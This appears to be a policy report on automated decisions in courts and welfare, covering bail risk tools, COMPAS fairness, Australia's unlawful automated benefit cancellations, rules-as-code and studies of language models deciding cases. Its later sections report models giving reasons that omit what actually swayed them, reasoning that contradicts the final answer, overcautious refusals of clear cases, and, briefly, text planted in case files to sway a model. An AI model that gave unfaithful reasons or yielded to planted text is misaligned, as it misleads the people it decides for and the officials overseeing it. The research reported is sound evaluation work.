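Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that many American counties use. The PSA gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new crime, and flags a high risk of violent crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) explains that the scores are based mainly on criminal history and age and do not use race or gender. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the court can ignore.

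*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that showing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to the commissioner, the court official who decided on bail, changed decisions modestly. The commissioner saw the PSA in a random half of hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among defendants who scored 5 for risk of new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less.

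None of the outcomes improved. In the PSA group, 28% of defendants had new criminal activity before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

They suggest two reasons. The scores didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and bail itself seemed to have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that bail would stop only about 5% of defendants from misbehaving. If that is right, even perfect predictions could not have improved outcomes much.

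Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the same trial to test whether the PSA made the commissioners' decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved without it, or did not impose it on someone who then misbehaved. The PSA did not improve the commissioners' accuracy. Following it automatically would have made decisions less accurate, mainly by imposing unnecessary bail. Letting a large language model decide would also have made them less accurate.

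That seems to contradict the finding that an algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The PSA's stricter cutoff for recommending cash bail may explain part of the difference. In a 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of the cases where the commissioner did not see it, while the commissioners imposed it in only 25%. A stricter decision-maker will impose more unnecessary bail even if it is equally good at judging who is risky. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness by holding the release rate constant. Their city had also developed its tool on local defendants and updated it several times.

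A tool can therefore work in one place and not in another. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommends that the county limit its use of the PSA's scores for missed court dates, clarify its procedures for overrides, and monitor their effects.

In the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would make the PSA available for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The county did not wait for the final report on its own study, which came out four years later.

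### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

The best-known argument about risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts have used for bail and, as in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, for sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and called the tool biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

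Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. By ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend. Both sides had their numbers right but were measuring different things. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been wrongly flagged by the tool, while Northpointe measured how many of the people it flagged did reoffend.

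A tool usually can't be fair in both ways when one group reoffends more than the other. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, the tool catches 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 80 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
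| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag means the same in both groups, but someone in Group A who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to get one. The general formula is:

share wrongly flagged = c × r/(1 − r) × (1 − p)/p

Here r is the share of the group that reoffends, c is the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and p is the share of flags that are correct. If c and p are the same for both groups, the result depends only on r. In the example, r/(1 − r) is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B, which explains the fourfold difference.

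A designer could require the tool to wrongly flag 10% of non-reoffenders in both groups. If it still caught 300 reoffenders in Group A, it would wrongly flag only 50 people there, and 86% of its flags in that group would be right, while the figure for Group B would still be 60%. A flag would then be much weaker evidence against someone in Group B, and people flagged in that group could complain that the court was detaining them on a lower probability of reoffending. The designer would also have to make the tool much more accurate for Group A, or else flag fewer people there and miss more reoffenders.

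The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend equally often or the tool makes no mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who relies on intuition, but few judges leave the records needed to do the calculation. The British model for benefit advances had the same problem with non-UK nationals.

So fixed criteria can be neutral only in a limited sense. They can ensure that two people with the same record get the same score, and that nobody raises the score of a defendant they dislike. But the criteria cannot be neutral about which kind of error to equalise. Someone has to choose that, along with the cutoff, before the tool is running.

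Tools of this kind usually count an arrest as reoffending, because nobody can observe crimes that the police miss. Some of the difference between 500 and 200 may therefore reflect heavier policing of Group A, even if the formula leaves out race. A model trained on caseworkers' old files can similarly reflect whom they used to investigate.

Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, argue that choices developers regard as technical can involve constitutional principles. They want developers to work closely with lawyers, and they say authorities should not use a tool unless they can show that it complies with public law. That is a sensible minimum, but lawyers have no special authority to choose between two kinds of fairness when the law permits both. A legislature that authorised a risk score could make that choice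 itself and publish the expected error rates for each group.

### Warnings for judges in China

Some Chinese courts use software that compares the sentence a judge proposes with those in similar past cases, and warns the judge if the difference is large. Suppose most thefts of a certain value have led to sentences of 8 to 12 months. A judge who proposes 2 months or 20 months will get a warning. The judge can still go ahead, and might have a good reason to, such as a thief who was stealing food or an unusually vulnerable victim.

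This kind of check could expose a judge who had taken a bribe or had a grudge against the defendant. Papagianneas's review of Chinese scholarship on court automation, *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, finds that consistency and supervision are among the main ideas in the debate. However, the software can't detect a bias that most judges share. If they have always given migrant workers 12 months and local residents 8 for the same theft, both sentences are within the usual range, while a judge who thought that range too harsh and gave everyone 4 months would get a warning.

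The effect also depends on who else sees the warning. If only the judge sees it, it is a reminder to check the file again. If it also goes to senior officials who influence the judge's career, the judge may choose the usual sentence rather than have to defend a better one. Stern, Liebman and colleagues caution in *Automating Fairness?* that the growing interest in algorithmic governance could be linked to attacks on judicial authority around the world.

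Other countries could not adopt the Chinese approach on the basis of its stated aims alone. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia, and argue that shared terms such as "transparency", "bias" and "fairness" are interpreted very differently. A court that wanted to restrain judges without giving their superiors more power over them could show the comparison to the defendant as well. A defendant who appealed would then have the kind of evidence that the defendants in *Armstrong* lacked.

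## How do errors enter when law is turned into code?

An encoding error is a mismatch between what the law requires and what a program does. Programmers can make one even when the law is short and the data are accurate, because legislators write statutes for human readers and leave questions open that programmers have to settle.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this on speed limits, which look like some of the easiest laws to automate. A driver is either over the limit or not, and the driver's reasons usually make no difference to whether they have committed an offence. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

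The programmers, third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to apply the letter of the law and another its intent. A third worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* reports that student programmers given the same speeds and limits wrote programs that issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Some of the students who applied the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since officers usually tolerate 5 or 10 miles an hour over the limit. The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own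 programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that one said she would if she could write in a secret exemption for herself, and the rest said no.

The students had no legal training, which probably widened the spread, but a lawyer could not have looked up all the answers either. An officer with a radar gun takes a reading and writes a ticket, so legislators have had little reason to specify how many offences drivers commit when their speed is measured continuously for an hour.

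### One offence or six hundred?

Suppose a sensor records drivers' speeds every second for ten minutes on a road with a 50 mile-an-hour limit. One driver holds a steady 60. Another tries to stay at the limit, and her readings alternate between 50 and 51.

| Rule in the program | Tickets for the driver at 60 | Tickets for the driver at 50–51 |
|---|---|---|
| One offence per reading over the limit | 600 | 300 |
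| One offence per unbroken run of readings over the limit | 1 | 300 |
| As above, but a new offence needs 60 seconds at or below the limit first | 1 | 1 |
| As above, and ignore anything up to 5 miles an hour over | 1 | 0 |

At $200 a ticket, the faster driver owes $120,000 for ten minutes of driving under the first rule. Under the second, which looks like the obvious fix, the more careful driver owes 300 times as much as the faster one. A programmer who tested that rule only on steady speeding would not notice the problem. The third rule works better, but only because somebody chose 60 seconds, a number that isn't in the statute, and the fourth needs another such number.

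Whoever chooses those numbers is making enforcement policy. Shay and her colleagues warned against leaving the coding of laws to outside contractors, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide details that look minor.

### When "must" became "may"

A program can also become wrong without anyone changing it. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people on unemployment and some other benefits who miss appointments or don't look for enough jobs. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) describes a largely automated system that covered about 641,000 people a month in late 2024. People who collect enough demerits enter a "Penalty Zone" if officials consider them capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the payment is cancelled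 and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

After the third failure, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded no reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment immediately. In April 2022 Parliament changed the law on this step, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains.

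| | Before 8 April 2022 | From 8 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Persistent failures and no reasonable excuse | The same |
| Wording | "the Secretary must, in accordance with that instrument, determine" that the payment is cancelled | "the Secretary may determine" that the payment is cancelled |
| What the official had to decide | Whether there was a reasonable excuse | Whether there was a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether to cancel |
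| What the computer did if there was no excuse | Cancelled the payment | Cancelled the payment |

The new wording let officials spare someone when cancellation would be pointless or inappropriate. The government's example was a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. But the system gave officials no chance to make this second decision, and they did not make it on their own initiative. By July 2024 the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

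### Why the checks missed it

In April 2021, when the bill was still a draft, Services Australia asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, why the bill replaced "must". It said a meeting on this and its other questions was "critically important". The department answered that the bill was meant to support existing practice, not change it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pressed the point. Inside the department, policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment would do.

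The quality checks then relied on the same mistaken belief. The department tested its software against its business rules, which describe what the system should do, but nobody had updated these rules for the amendment. This kind of test finds code that departs from the rules, but software that matches outdated rules still passes. Services Australia also had staff who checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but they were unlikely to flag the automatic cancellations because the agency believed these were lawful.

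External lawyers found the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost ten months to stop the cancellations, although draft legal advice in March 2024 had made the risk fairly certain. It did not tell the Ombudsman until November 2024.

### Paying for a decision nobody made

The department compensated only people who, in its view, would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. In a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People who disagreed had to find evidence from up to three years earlier, and the department's first letter did not include the cancellation date.

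Robodebt's victims could in principle show what they had really earned, but no such record could settle whether these job seekers should have kept their payments, because that depended on a judgement no official had made. The simplest answer would have been to repay everyone, even though a lawful decision might have denied some of them the money. That seems reasonable, particularly as the government had made the mistake and the sums were small. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received about 873,000 Australian dollars, or roughly $1,445 each. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service.

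These cancellations are still on hold. Simon Duggan, the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, expects them to resume in early 2027, once there are safeguards that include human decision-making (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). Two other penalties restarted on 26 October 2026. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to restart them. The 2022 act also required the department to set out protections for people subject to automated decisions, but it still has only a draft.

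### Five kinds of encoding error

The Australian system had other faults, which together with earlier cases illustrate most of the ways code can depart from the law.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading | The program applies a meaning the law doesn't have | The Australian system started a four-week deadline from the wrong notice, which cost people about two days |
| Lost exception | The program leaves out a condition or safeguard | The same system put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before their capability assessments were complete |
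| Standard forced into a rule | A list or number replaces a judgement | A program accepts only a hospital certificate as a "reasonable excuse" (an invented case) |
| Stale law | The law changes and the program doesn't | The automatic cancellations after April 2022 |
| Bad input | The program applies the right rule to wrong facts | English motorway cameras used a speed limit that had just changed |

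One fault can belong to two categories. The cancellations after April 2022 came from outdated law, but they also turned a discretion into a rule. Turning a standard into a number is not always an error. Australian law lets the government define "persistent" failures in a published legal instrument, so counting demerits is lawful. It would be an error for a programmer to choose the number without that authority.

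A small misreading of the law can affect many people. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is offering compensation for five years of cancellations under the four-week deadline, according to its *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The Ombudsman's second report, which raises concerns about these cancellations, cites a Guardian article on an analysis that found more than 300,000 Australians had lost payments illegally.

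Better code does not correct bad inputs. Private employment companies record most of the failures that lead to penalties, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the background information they passed to Services Australia was often minimal and generic. From July to September 2024, 61% of the agency's findings that someone was not capable of meeting their requirements were due to newly disclosed information, so a program could have added up those people's demerits correctly and still treated them wrongly.

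Repairs can introduce errors too. The department fixed two faults that had kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, but the fixes caused a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. Deloitte reviewed the whole system in 2025 and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

### Publishing the code and testing it

One remedy is for the government to publish the code alongside the statute, an approach known as "rules as code". In *COHUBICOL Research Study on Computational Law*, McBride and Diver arrange the practices covered by this term on a spectrum, from producing legal documents that a computer can process to having officials draft laws in a special programming language from the start.

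If the Australian department had published its rule for cancellations, a welfare lawyer could have compared "no excuse, so cancel" with the statute's "may" and seen the problem in 2022. But publication only helps if somebody looks, and few welfare lawyers read code. The legislature also has to say which version prevails when the two differ, because a programmer's mistake becomes law if the code prevails. If the statute prevails, the code is only a public record of how the agency reads the law, and a court can correct it.

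Lawyers can also write test cases that pair a set of facts with the result the law requires. For the 2022 amendment, one test might have described a person who misses a nine o'clock appointment without a reasonable excuse and arrives at three. The required result is that the system refers the case to an official, who decides whether to cancel. The Australian system would have failed this test.

The lawyer has to write the tests from the current statute, because tests based on the agency's business rules would repeat any mistake in those rules. Tests also cover only a sample of cases. A benefit with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million possible combinations, and the program may be wrong in unusual ones that nobody thinks to test.

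### Catala

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law, in 2021. Discover Magazine's *Programming Language Converts Laws Into 'Provably Correct' Computer Code* quotes their argument that some law leaves so little to interpretation that it is really an algorithm. A lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together and write each piece of code next to the paragraph it translates, so they can see which code to check when the legislature amends a paragraph.

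Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and Catala lets programmers organize code the same way. For example, its developers translated a US law that lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from tax, or $500,000 for many married couples. In Catala, $250,000 is the default and $500,000 is an exception, which the programmer writes beside the paragraph of the statute that creates it.

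If two conflicting exceptions apply to the same person and nobody has specified which takes priority, a Catala program reports an error. In most programming languages, the result would depend on the order in which the programmer wrote the conditions, so the programmer might make a choice about the law without realising it. The developers also tried Catala on French family benefits and found a bug in the government's software.

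Catala helps much less with a word like "may", which has no formula to translate. A program can at most send the case to an official. A lawyer and a programmer working side by side can also share a misreading, as two Australian agencies did.

### Language models as translators

Writing code this carefully takes time, so researchers have tried having language models write the first draft. In experiments published in 2025, researchers at Georgetown University asked models to turn American food assistance and Medicaid rules into code. The models did better when the rules were simple and the instructions detailed, and the researchers concluded that people still had to review the output. Models have improved a great deal since, so those experiments are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes.

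When translating a statute into code takes little work, a new kind of check also becomes practical. An agency could repeat the 52-programmer experiment as a test by having several models translate the same statute separately and running all the versions on the same 10,000 invented cases. If the results differ in 100 cases, lawyers can study those and decide what the law requires. In the speeding example, the versions would soon give different results for the driver at 50–51. The check would miss any mistake that all the models made, and models trained on similar text may well misread a statute in the same way.

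A model could also compare every amendment with the existing code and warn the agency when "must" changes to "may". But Services Australia's staff raised that change a year before it became law, and accepted the assurance that nothing would be different. A model's warning would be more effective only if it blocked further cancellations until a lawyer had approved the code in writing.

### What a proof can establish

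Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it should do. Unlike tests, a proof covers every possible input. Catala's developers, for example, proved that the main steps of their compiler, which turns Catala into code a computer can run, preserve the meaning of what the lawyer and programmer wrote.

Suppose the Australian department had proved that its system met this specification: "If a person in the Penalty Zone has a third failure and no reasonable excuse, cancel the payment." The proof would have been valid on 7 April 2022 and still valid the next day, when the cancellations became unlawful. A proof shows that the code meets the specification, but a person or model has to read the statute to judge whether the specification is right.

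That reading is easier to check if the specification is short. An agency could prove a single property and leave most of its system unproved. The property might be "no payment stops unless an official has recorded a decision to stop it, separately from the decision about the excuse". A member of Parliament with no technical training could compare that sentence with the act. The proof would guarantee that an official had recorded the decision, but not that the official had thought about it.

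## Can a language model apply written criteria reliably?

A language model can apply a standard such as "reasonable excuse" without a list of the excuses that count, so agencies could automate decisions they previously had to leave to officials. Researchers have begun testing how well models do this on court cases, benefit claims and consumer complaints.

### From a case file to a decision

Suppose a city uses a model to decide appeals against speeding fines. A program assembles one long text from the city's instructions, the law, the official guidance and the driver's file. If the guidance is too long to include, the program searches it and adds the passages that look relevant. The model then repeatedly calculates which words are likely to come next and chooses among them, building its answer a piece at a time. Many recent models write out their working first. The answer contains a decision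 in a fixed form, such as "cancel" or "uphold", and a paragraph of reasons. A second program reads the decision and either cancels the fine or sends the driver a reminder.

A model's answers depend on its training and usually on some chance, so before relying on them the city has to check that the model decides the same case the same way each time, even when the driver describes it in different words. The city also has to check that traits such as race make no difference, and that the written reasons reflect the actual basis for the decision, because a driver can't contest an undisclosed reason.

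### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026; first released in 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. In the case, a general was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether a precedent supported the conviction or its reversal, and whether the general was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. His attitude had no obvious bearing on his guilt. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

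The judges were more lenient to the remorseful general and paid little attention to precedent. GPT-4o relied on precedent and was not more lenient when the general was remorseful. When he was remorseful but precedent supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only 40% of the judges did.

GPT-4o did not follow precedent as closely as that suggests. Its results imply that it also upheld about three quarters of the convictions when precedent supported reversal. These were not necessarily errors, because the precedent wasn't binding, but Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards the lower court's decision. A city that used such a model to hear appeals against its own fines would have to test for this bias.

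The set-up may also partly explain why remorse did not affect GPT-4o's decisions. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it worked partly from summaries, which may have left out some of the hints about the general's character. Of four other models that could read everything, three responded to the general's character in at least one setting, and the newest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, did not.

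### A car crash under a rule and a standard

The follow-up used a more ordinary case, in which a passenger suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a crash. The court had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or of Nebraska, which had no cap. A court in Wyoming had to follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the crash happened. A court in South Dakota had to follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. For the purposes of the experiment, that was the state where both people lived.

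Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, under the standard as well as the rule. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case gave it 52% of the time. Some judges seem to have mixed up where the passenger lived. Others may have disliked the cap, since only 31% applied it, although under the designers' reading of the law the cap applied in 46% of their cases.

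The comparison is fairer for the rule than for the standard, because Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. One judge chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, and dismissed the shared home state as trivial. A standard permits that kind of weighing, but GPT-5 applied it as if it were a rule that always favours the shared home state. This made its decisions predictable, but an agency that adopts a standard to leave room for unusual cases might not get that room from a model.

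How much this matters depends on the job. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran point out that GPT-4o decided like law students who took the same test, and they doubt that students make better judges than professionals. But appeal judges help develop the law, while an official who hears appeals against speeding fines mostly applies it. A model that decides like a conscientious student might suit that work, as long as a person handles the cases nobody foresaw.

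### The same case, decided twice

Older models often failed the simplest test of reliability, giving the same answer each time they were asked the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in hard legal disputes on which appeal judges had disagreed. According to Posner and Saran, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half the questions, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

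GPT-5, which is already more than a year old, did far better on the car crash case, with all 200 runs correct across eight versions. This suggests an error rate below about 1.5% on those versions. That would be low enough for many purposes if it held for other cases, but results from one case are weak evidence that it would.

An agency can reduce the effect of chance by running each case several times. The table shows what happens if it runs an appeal five times and uses the majority result.

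| Chance that one run cancels the fine | Chance that the majority cancels it | Chance that all five runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |
| 60% | 68% | 9% |

Voting helps least in close cases, where the result depends most on chance. The agency could instead send every split vote to an official. Officials would then see 91% of appeals like the one in the bottom row, but also 41% of those like the one in the middle row, so they would still have many appeals to decide.

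Consistency is also easy to mistake for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model tested chose sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and treated this as a sign of greater accuracy. But a clerk who always wrote down the average sentence would score perfectly on that measure, even if most of the judges were too harsh.

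### The same case in other words

An agency could make a model give the same answer every time it reads the same text by fixing the random numbers it uses. That would hide the role of luck in the model's decisions without removing it, because a driver who wrote "my daughter" instead of "my child" might still get a different result.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five questions about the meaning of contracts. According to the summary by Purushothama, Min and colleagues in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), the answers depended considerably on the wording, across various models and ways of reading their output.

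Purushothama and colleagues then ran a broader test with 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a policy for "landscaping" covers a contractor who installs a trampoline. They asked 14 models with downloadable weights and GPT-4 each question in nine ways. Changes as slight as asking "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?" could reverse the answer. The models' answers also matched those of ordinary people only moderately at best. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, likewise conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

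The insurance test is a poor guide to today's best models because it used older models and measured the first word of the answer, which gave the models no chance to reason before answering. When Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to GPT-5, it still gave the expected answer in the car crash case every time.

Changing the instructions can have side effects, though. In the war crimes case, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, as real judges do. GPT-4o mentioned the general's remorse but dismissed it, and precedent no longer had a clear effect on its decisions. A city that added a sentence about compassion to its instructions might unintentionally change other aspects of the model's decisions.

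The most useful test for an enforcement agency concerns how the file is worded. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took real complaints by Americans about financial companies and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, suggesting writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and places. The models were supposed to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

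Small language models made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites changed facts that mattered (one checker flagged 3.3% of rewrites and another 11.7%), but decisions also differed among rewrites that neither checker flagged. Small models like these are cheap, which makes them tempting for an agency with a large caseload.

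### Irrelevant traits and skilled advocates

Priest found that little of the instability was discrimination. Complaints written in a style that sounded older, more educated or higher-class did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. All three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to relevant facts as to style. By comparison, the racial gap in Florida officers' speeding discounts was nine percentage points. The two studies measure different things, but they suggest that arbitrariness may be a bigger problem than prejudice for this kind of model.

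Rewriting every complaint in one plain style beforehand removed most of the gaps by education and class in GPT-4o-mini's decisions. It did not make individual decisions more stable, and it reversed two of Jev's gaps.

The question an agency asks can matter more than which model it uses. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on criminal justice scenarios with two people who differed in race and sometimes also in sex or age. When asked what should happen, both models treated the two people equally every time. When asked what does happen, GPT-5.5 still did, but Opus 4.6 gave an unequal answer in 93% of the scenarios that varied only race. Such an answer may be statistically correct, but it would be a bad basis for a penalty, so an agency should ask "does this file show fraud?" rather than "is this person likely to commit fraud?"

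Models may also lean towards one side of a dispute. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on what counts as reasonable. The models broadly tracked people's views, but their answers tended to favour the government and corporations, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The government is a party to every appeal against a fine, so even a slight lean would favour the same side each time, whereas the leanings of individual officials at least partly cancel out.

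Other irrelevant details have mixed effects. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige influenced models less than it influences people, but that models were more inclined than people to see victims as virtuous. The results varied between models and between runs.

A good argument should influence a decision, but a skilled advocate should not win a weak case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals that had divided judges in the United States, England and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or versions of models acted as judge. Each advocate argued each side equally often on average, so each would win about half the time if skill made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in roughly 66% to 79% of cases when the judge was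 a large model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and in about 90% when it was one of DeepSeek's.

Lawyers' skill influences human judges too, and the experiment doesn't show by how much. It also used only hard cases, where argument matters most. But a driver who writes a clumsy letter would be at a disadvantage to one whose letter is drafted by a good model. Someone can also put text in a case file to sway the model, which is a different problem from skilled argument.

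### When a fact is missing

Officials often have to judge whether they have enough information to decide a case. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested this with Colorado's labour department, using the department's guidance on unemployment claims. The law contains standards such as whether a pay cut was "unreasonable", and the files were either complete or missing a fact that mattered. In one case, a worker had been dismissed over drug use on the job. The law set five requirements and the file covered only four, so the right answer was that nobody could decide the case yet.

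Four leading AI platforms, all given the relevant law and guidance, averaged 15% accuracy on the incomplete files because they usually decided the case despite the missing information. Stronger instructions to hold back made them refuse to decide clear cases as well. Accuracy across all the cases rose to 89% with a procedure in which the model first lists what the law requires, then checks the file for each item, and decides only if nothing is missing.

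Michigan's fraud system treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud, which shows why it matters how a system handles missing information. Older coded rules stop when an input is blank, and the checklist restores that advantage. But one wrong answer in nine is still far too many for a system that works without an official.

Language models that sound cautious still need a checklist. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with human experts on disability certificates and found that both decided inconsistently. The models scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, but the scores were unrelated to how consistently either group decided.

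### Do the reasons explain the decision?

A model can give respectable reasons for a decision without mentioning something else that influenced it. In one version of the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. The general's character now affected its answers, but its explanations never mentioned this.

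The human judges did not mention sympathy either, although it influenced them. In three of the 31 cases, a judge gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, perhaps because of the time limit. GPT-4o never contradicted itself like that in 100 runs. But in their much larger experiment, Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model's reasoning occasionally favoured one party while its last line named the other.

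Good prose makes such problems harder to spot. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models sat the exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board. They averaged 72% on factual questions but less than 40% on legal reasoning. The examiners commented that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". But Posner and Saran judged all of GPT-5's explanations in the car crash case to be clear and accurate.

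An auditor can test a model's reasons by changing one fact and running the case again. This isn't possible with a judge or other official, who can't forget the first decision. Suppose the model upholds a fine because the driver sent no evidence of a hospital visit. The auditor can add a hospital letter to the file and run the case again several times. If the model still upholds the fine, the missing letter was not the real reason, or not the only one. The auditor can also change only the driver's name to see whether it affects the decision.

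### A new model under the old criteria

Moving to a new model can change an agency's decisions even if its criteria stay the same. In the car crash case, Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o gave the expected answer in 90% of runs, the later GPT-4.1 in 50%, and GPT-5 in all of them. GPT-4.1 gave that answer every time under South Dakota's standard but never under Wyoming's simple rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. A court that upgraded from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have reversed the result in nearly every Wyoming case.

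A new version of a language model may apply the same written criteria differently because its answers also depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The new version has different weights, perhaps because it was trained on different texts or trained differently in how to respond, so it may interpret "reasonable excuse" more broadly or more narrowly. Unlike a rewrite of the model's instructions, this change can happen without anyone intending it.

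Buying a cheaper model can have the same effect. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which applicants can meet in several ways. The frontier models were right every time, while GPT-5-nano, a small, inexpensive model, scored 48.8%.

Past decisions can also affect how a model applies written criteria, if the system retrieves similar cases and shows them to the model. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a written policy along with earlier cases, and found that the model's decisions shifted toward the recorded outcomes of those cases. Most of the test cases were close calls under the policy. Consistency with past decisions is often desirable, but this effect could also cause a run of mistaken refusals to lead to more refusals.

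An agency that wants fixed criteria should keep a set of test cases with agreed answers and run them on every new version of the model before using it. If the answers change, using the new version would change the agency's policy, and the agency should announce that as it would a new rule. Using a model whose weights the agency can store also helps, because a company that runs its own model can withdraw an old version.

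### Assisting asylum officials and benefits staff

Governments mostly use language models to help officials, at least where the decisions have serious consequences. Britain's Home Office gives its asylum staff tools that summarise interview transcripts and search its information about applicants' home countries, but an official still decides whether to grant asylum. PYMNTS's *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (2026) reports that the department may be investigated over its use of AI in asylum processing, after research by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, raised questions about accuracy, transparency and safeguards.

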